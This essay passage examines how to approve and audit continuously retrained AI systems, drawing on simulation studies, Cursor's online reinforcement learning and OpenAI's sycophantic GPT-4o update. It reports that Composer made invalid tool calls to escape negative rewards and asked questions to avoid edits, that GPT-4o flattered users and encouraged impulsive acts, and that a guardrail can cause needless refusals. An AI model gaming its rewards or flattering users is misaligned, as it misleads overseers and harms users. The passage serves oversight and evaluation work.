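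To measure the risk, Feng and colleagues simulated developers who repeatedly proposed new versions of a diagnostic program. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if neither score fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

In one simulation, each proposal lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the developer alternated which score was lowered. Each proposal was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two consecutive proposals together lowered both scores by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average specificity of the last approved version in 50 runs. Sensitivity was within half a point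 of specificity in every case.

| Approval policy | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions and limit total error | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposal only with the latest version led to a loss of almost 7 points in the steady decline. Always comparing with the first version prevented most of this loss, but worked badly when the program improved at first. Once specificity had risen from about 70 to 80 percent, a version that lost most of that gain could still pass. This policy approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds, and the quality of the program in use rose and fell with the proposals.

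The last policy in the table avoids both problems. It compares each proposal with every approved version, so quality, once gained, is hard to lose. It also limits the total error, because bad versions sometimes pass by chance. If a test wrongly passes a bad version 5 percent of the time, a developer who submits 100 bad versions can expect five approvals. Feng and colleagues therefore set an error budget of 20 percent for a moving window of time. If that budget is split equally among 16 tests, each can have an error rate of at most 1.25 percent. In a variant of the policy, the developer regains part of the budget by proving that a new version is better than an earlier benchmark.

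Stricter tests delay good updates as well as bad ones. When the developer retrained the program on a growing set of patients, the strict policy ended with almost the same specificity as approving every update (95.4 percent compared with 95.8), but its average specificity over the whole period was lower (85.8 percent compared with 92.8). The first version, left unchanged, had a specificity of 68.8 percent and a sensitivity of 57.4 percent, so delaying updates reduced performance much less than forbidding them did.

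These results depend on a stable patient population. In another simulation, the proposed versions were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The strict policy approved some of them and finished with a specificity of 63.2 percent, whereas keeping the first version would have given 77.2 percent. This is strong evidence for the premise about bounded inputs, because it shows that a good approval policy can make a system worse when recent data predicts the near future poorly. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the versions' ranking stays reasonably constant before using their policies.

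American law partly prevents a decline in one company's device from lowering the standard for its competitors. Many devices get clearance because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the new one must be compared with the version cleared before any changes under the plan. However, a changed version can become the standard of comparison once it has gone through a later clearance.

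### Retraining every few hours at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, works much faster than any of these legal procedures. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that releasing a new checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

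The updates come quickly because the training method estimates how to improve a model from the results of that model's own suggestions, which makes data from an older version less useful. If a regulator held back each version for a week of tests, the company would also have to wait a week for the data it needs to train the next one.

A simplified version of Tab's reward is 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

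0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore encourages the model to make a suggestion only when p is above 25 percent. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28 percent higher share of them. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. The company's account does not mention any tests that a Tab checkpoint must pass before release.

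Cursor does test each update to Composer, its agent for larger programming tasks, before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues explain that in each five-hour cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens from users' sessions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint on a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. In a live A/B test of Composer 1.5, its edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response times fell by 10.3 percent.

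Jackson and colleagues do not say how large the test sets are or whether Cursor also compares each checkpoint with a much older one. Both affect the risk of creep. Suppose a checkpoint and its predecessor attempt the same 1,000 tasks and get different results on 50 of them. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 1.4 points, so a true decline of 0.5 points would usually not be statistically significant. At Cursor's fastest update rate, twenty such declines would take just over four days. Composer's training aims for improvement, so the behaviour it rewards is unlikely to decline this way, but something else could, such as the security of the code Composer writes.

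The live system has also rewarded behaviour Cursor did not want. At first, the company discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor corrected the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

In another case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user questions. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40 percent chance of being good has an expected reward of −0.2, so a question scores higher. Cursor deliberately built the same incentive into Tab's reward to keep the model silent when it is unsure, but in Composer it made the rate of edits fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

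Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use than in simulations because real users want to get their work done. This is plausible when a programming assistant stops writing code, because users notice within minutes. They are much less likely to notice a security flaw that nobody exploits until the following year.

Both corrections also changed the update rule. Under a strict approval, Cursor would have had to keep using a faulty reward until someone authorised a new one. A workable approval would therefore specify which parts of the rule the company can repair without new authorisation. It could, for example, let the company penalise a newly discovered trick at once, as long as it recorded the change and reran the full set of tests.

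### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the subject, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

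OpenAI tested the update extensively before releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also runs safety checks before it tries a model on users, though these mostly look for direct harm by malicious people. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

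The A/B test was especially unsuited to detecting the problem. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also use to judge new models. If users tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the test then counts this as an improvement. A gate that relies on the same signal as the update rule will miss the same problems.

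The update also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI initially assessed that together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A plan that tests each permitted change separately would miss such an interaction.

By Sunday 27 April, user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could roll back because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o and could send users' requests to it, so it did not have to rebuild anything or find out which ratings had caused the fault.

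GPT-4o was also easier to roll back than a continuously trained model would have been, because OpenAI had made only five major updates of this kind in about a year. If it had released a new version every five hours after that Friday, about 14 more would have followed by Monday, each built on the faulty one. To remove the fault reliably, OpenAI would have had to discard everything the model had learned since Thursday. In any case, restoring the old model could not undo what people had done on the new one's advice.

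OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a number. These changes are sensible, but they came after the failure. An approved gate therefore needs a procedure for adding tests, and an auditor should ask how quickly the operator can withdraw an update that passed all the existing ones.

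### Freezing the system or correcting it continuously

The oldest alternative is to freeze the system and certify every significant change before release. Auditors and users then know which version is in use, and for a system that doses a dangerous drug, that knowledge may be worth a long delay. But known faults remain until the next version is certified, and performance can decline as conditions change.

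Others argue that no approval in advance can be enough, so operators should keep looking for faults and correcting them. In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that it says supports this view. NIST says the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt (a request written to make an AI system break its rules). It recommends that organisations have their own teams search for such prompts, update the guardrails continuously, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

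The proof, by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. It assumes a checker that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. It also assumes, at first, that prompts can have any length and that infinitely many of them are unacceptable. The argument runs as follows:

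1. Take a large number n and consider statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify one of these statements. A program could then go through all the prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
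4. This program would be short. If n is 1,000,000, storing n takes 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. It would therefore output, with about 10,020 bits, a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million.
5. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any of these statements, even though many are true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from the proof. The fact that the checker cannot verify is about the length of programs, and a filter does not need to verify that fact to block a prompt. For example, no prompt would evade a filter that blocked every prompt, although such a filter would be useless.

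Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of possible prompts is finite, so a complete list of the unacceptable ones could exist in principle, but it would be far too long to compile. In one branch of this second proof, the statement about program length is false, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker does not accept the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify.

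The practical advice is still good because the evidence for it comes from experience. Vassilev cites research in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. The GPT-4o update shows that a large set of tests can miss a serious fault even when nobody is trying to deceive the testers. But an auditor cannot determine from either the proof or the record of attacks how many harmful updates a particular gate will miss.

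Continuous correction also creates the problem that approving the process was meant to solve, because every new guardrail changes the deployed state and may have side effects. For instance, a guardrail might make a medical assistant refuse legitimate questions about overdoses. Someone has to test these changes too, or at least keep the previous guardrails so that the operator can restore them.

### What each approach costs

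Approving a process can make it less clear who is responsible for a harmful state. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, it is clearly at fault. If it follows the plan but the tests miss the harm, the manufacturer can point to the approval, and the regulator can point out that the manufacturer designed the tests.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when users help to train the system. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, imagines a developer that takes effective steps to prevent racial discrimination. Another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally makes it discriminate. The agent probably lacks the expertise to detect the change, and the developer, which has that expertise, no longer controls the model. Regulators could monitor each user's version, though this may intrude on users' privacy, or restrict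 how developers let their models change, which could block useful learning as well as harmful learning.

| Approach | Safety | Performance | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze and recertify | Known faults stay until the next certificate | Improvements wait, and results may worsen as the world changes | Clearest, since each certificate covers one state |
| Approve the process | Users get any harmful state that the gate misses, and small declines can add up | Planned updates arrive quickly, though strict tests delay some | Clear if the operator broke the plan, but disputed if the plan allowed the harm |
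| Monitor and correct | Some users suffer harm before anyone notices it | Updates arrive without delay | Depends on records of each change, who noticed the fault and when they acted |

For most fast-changing systems, a combination is better than any one of these. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and that updates in between be approved automatically, because their methods can't control errors indefinitely without delaying many good updates. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter from a course on AI systems that process personal data, says that many organisations already retrain a model fully every month or year and make smaller updates when something urgent comes up. A full retraining is a good time for a thorough audit, and the version that passes can serve as the fixed reference for later updates.

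The operator should also keep that version ready to serve, so it can return to a state that someone has examined. If the limit for the whole period is a 2-point fall from the reference, the gate should reject any update that takes the system past that limit, however small the change from the previous state. The operator can then monitor for harms that the gate does not measure, and should add a test for each one it finds. Someone who disputes a decision made between two reviews will still need a saved copy of the state that made it.
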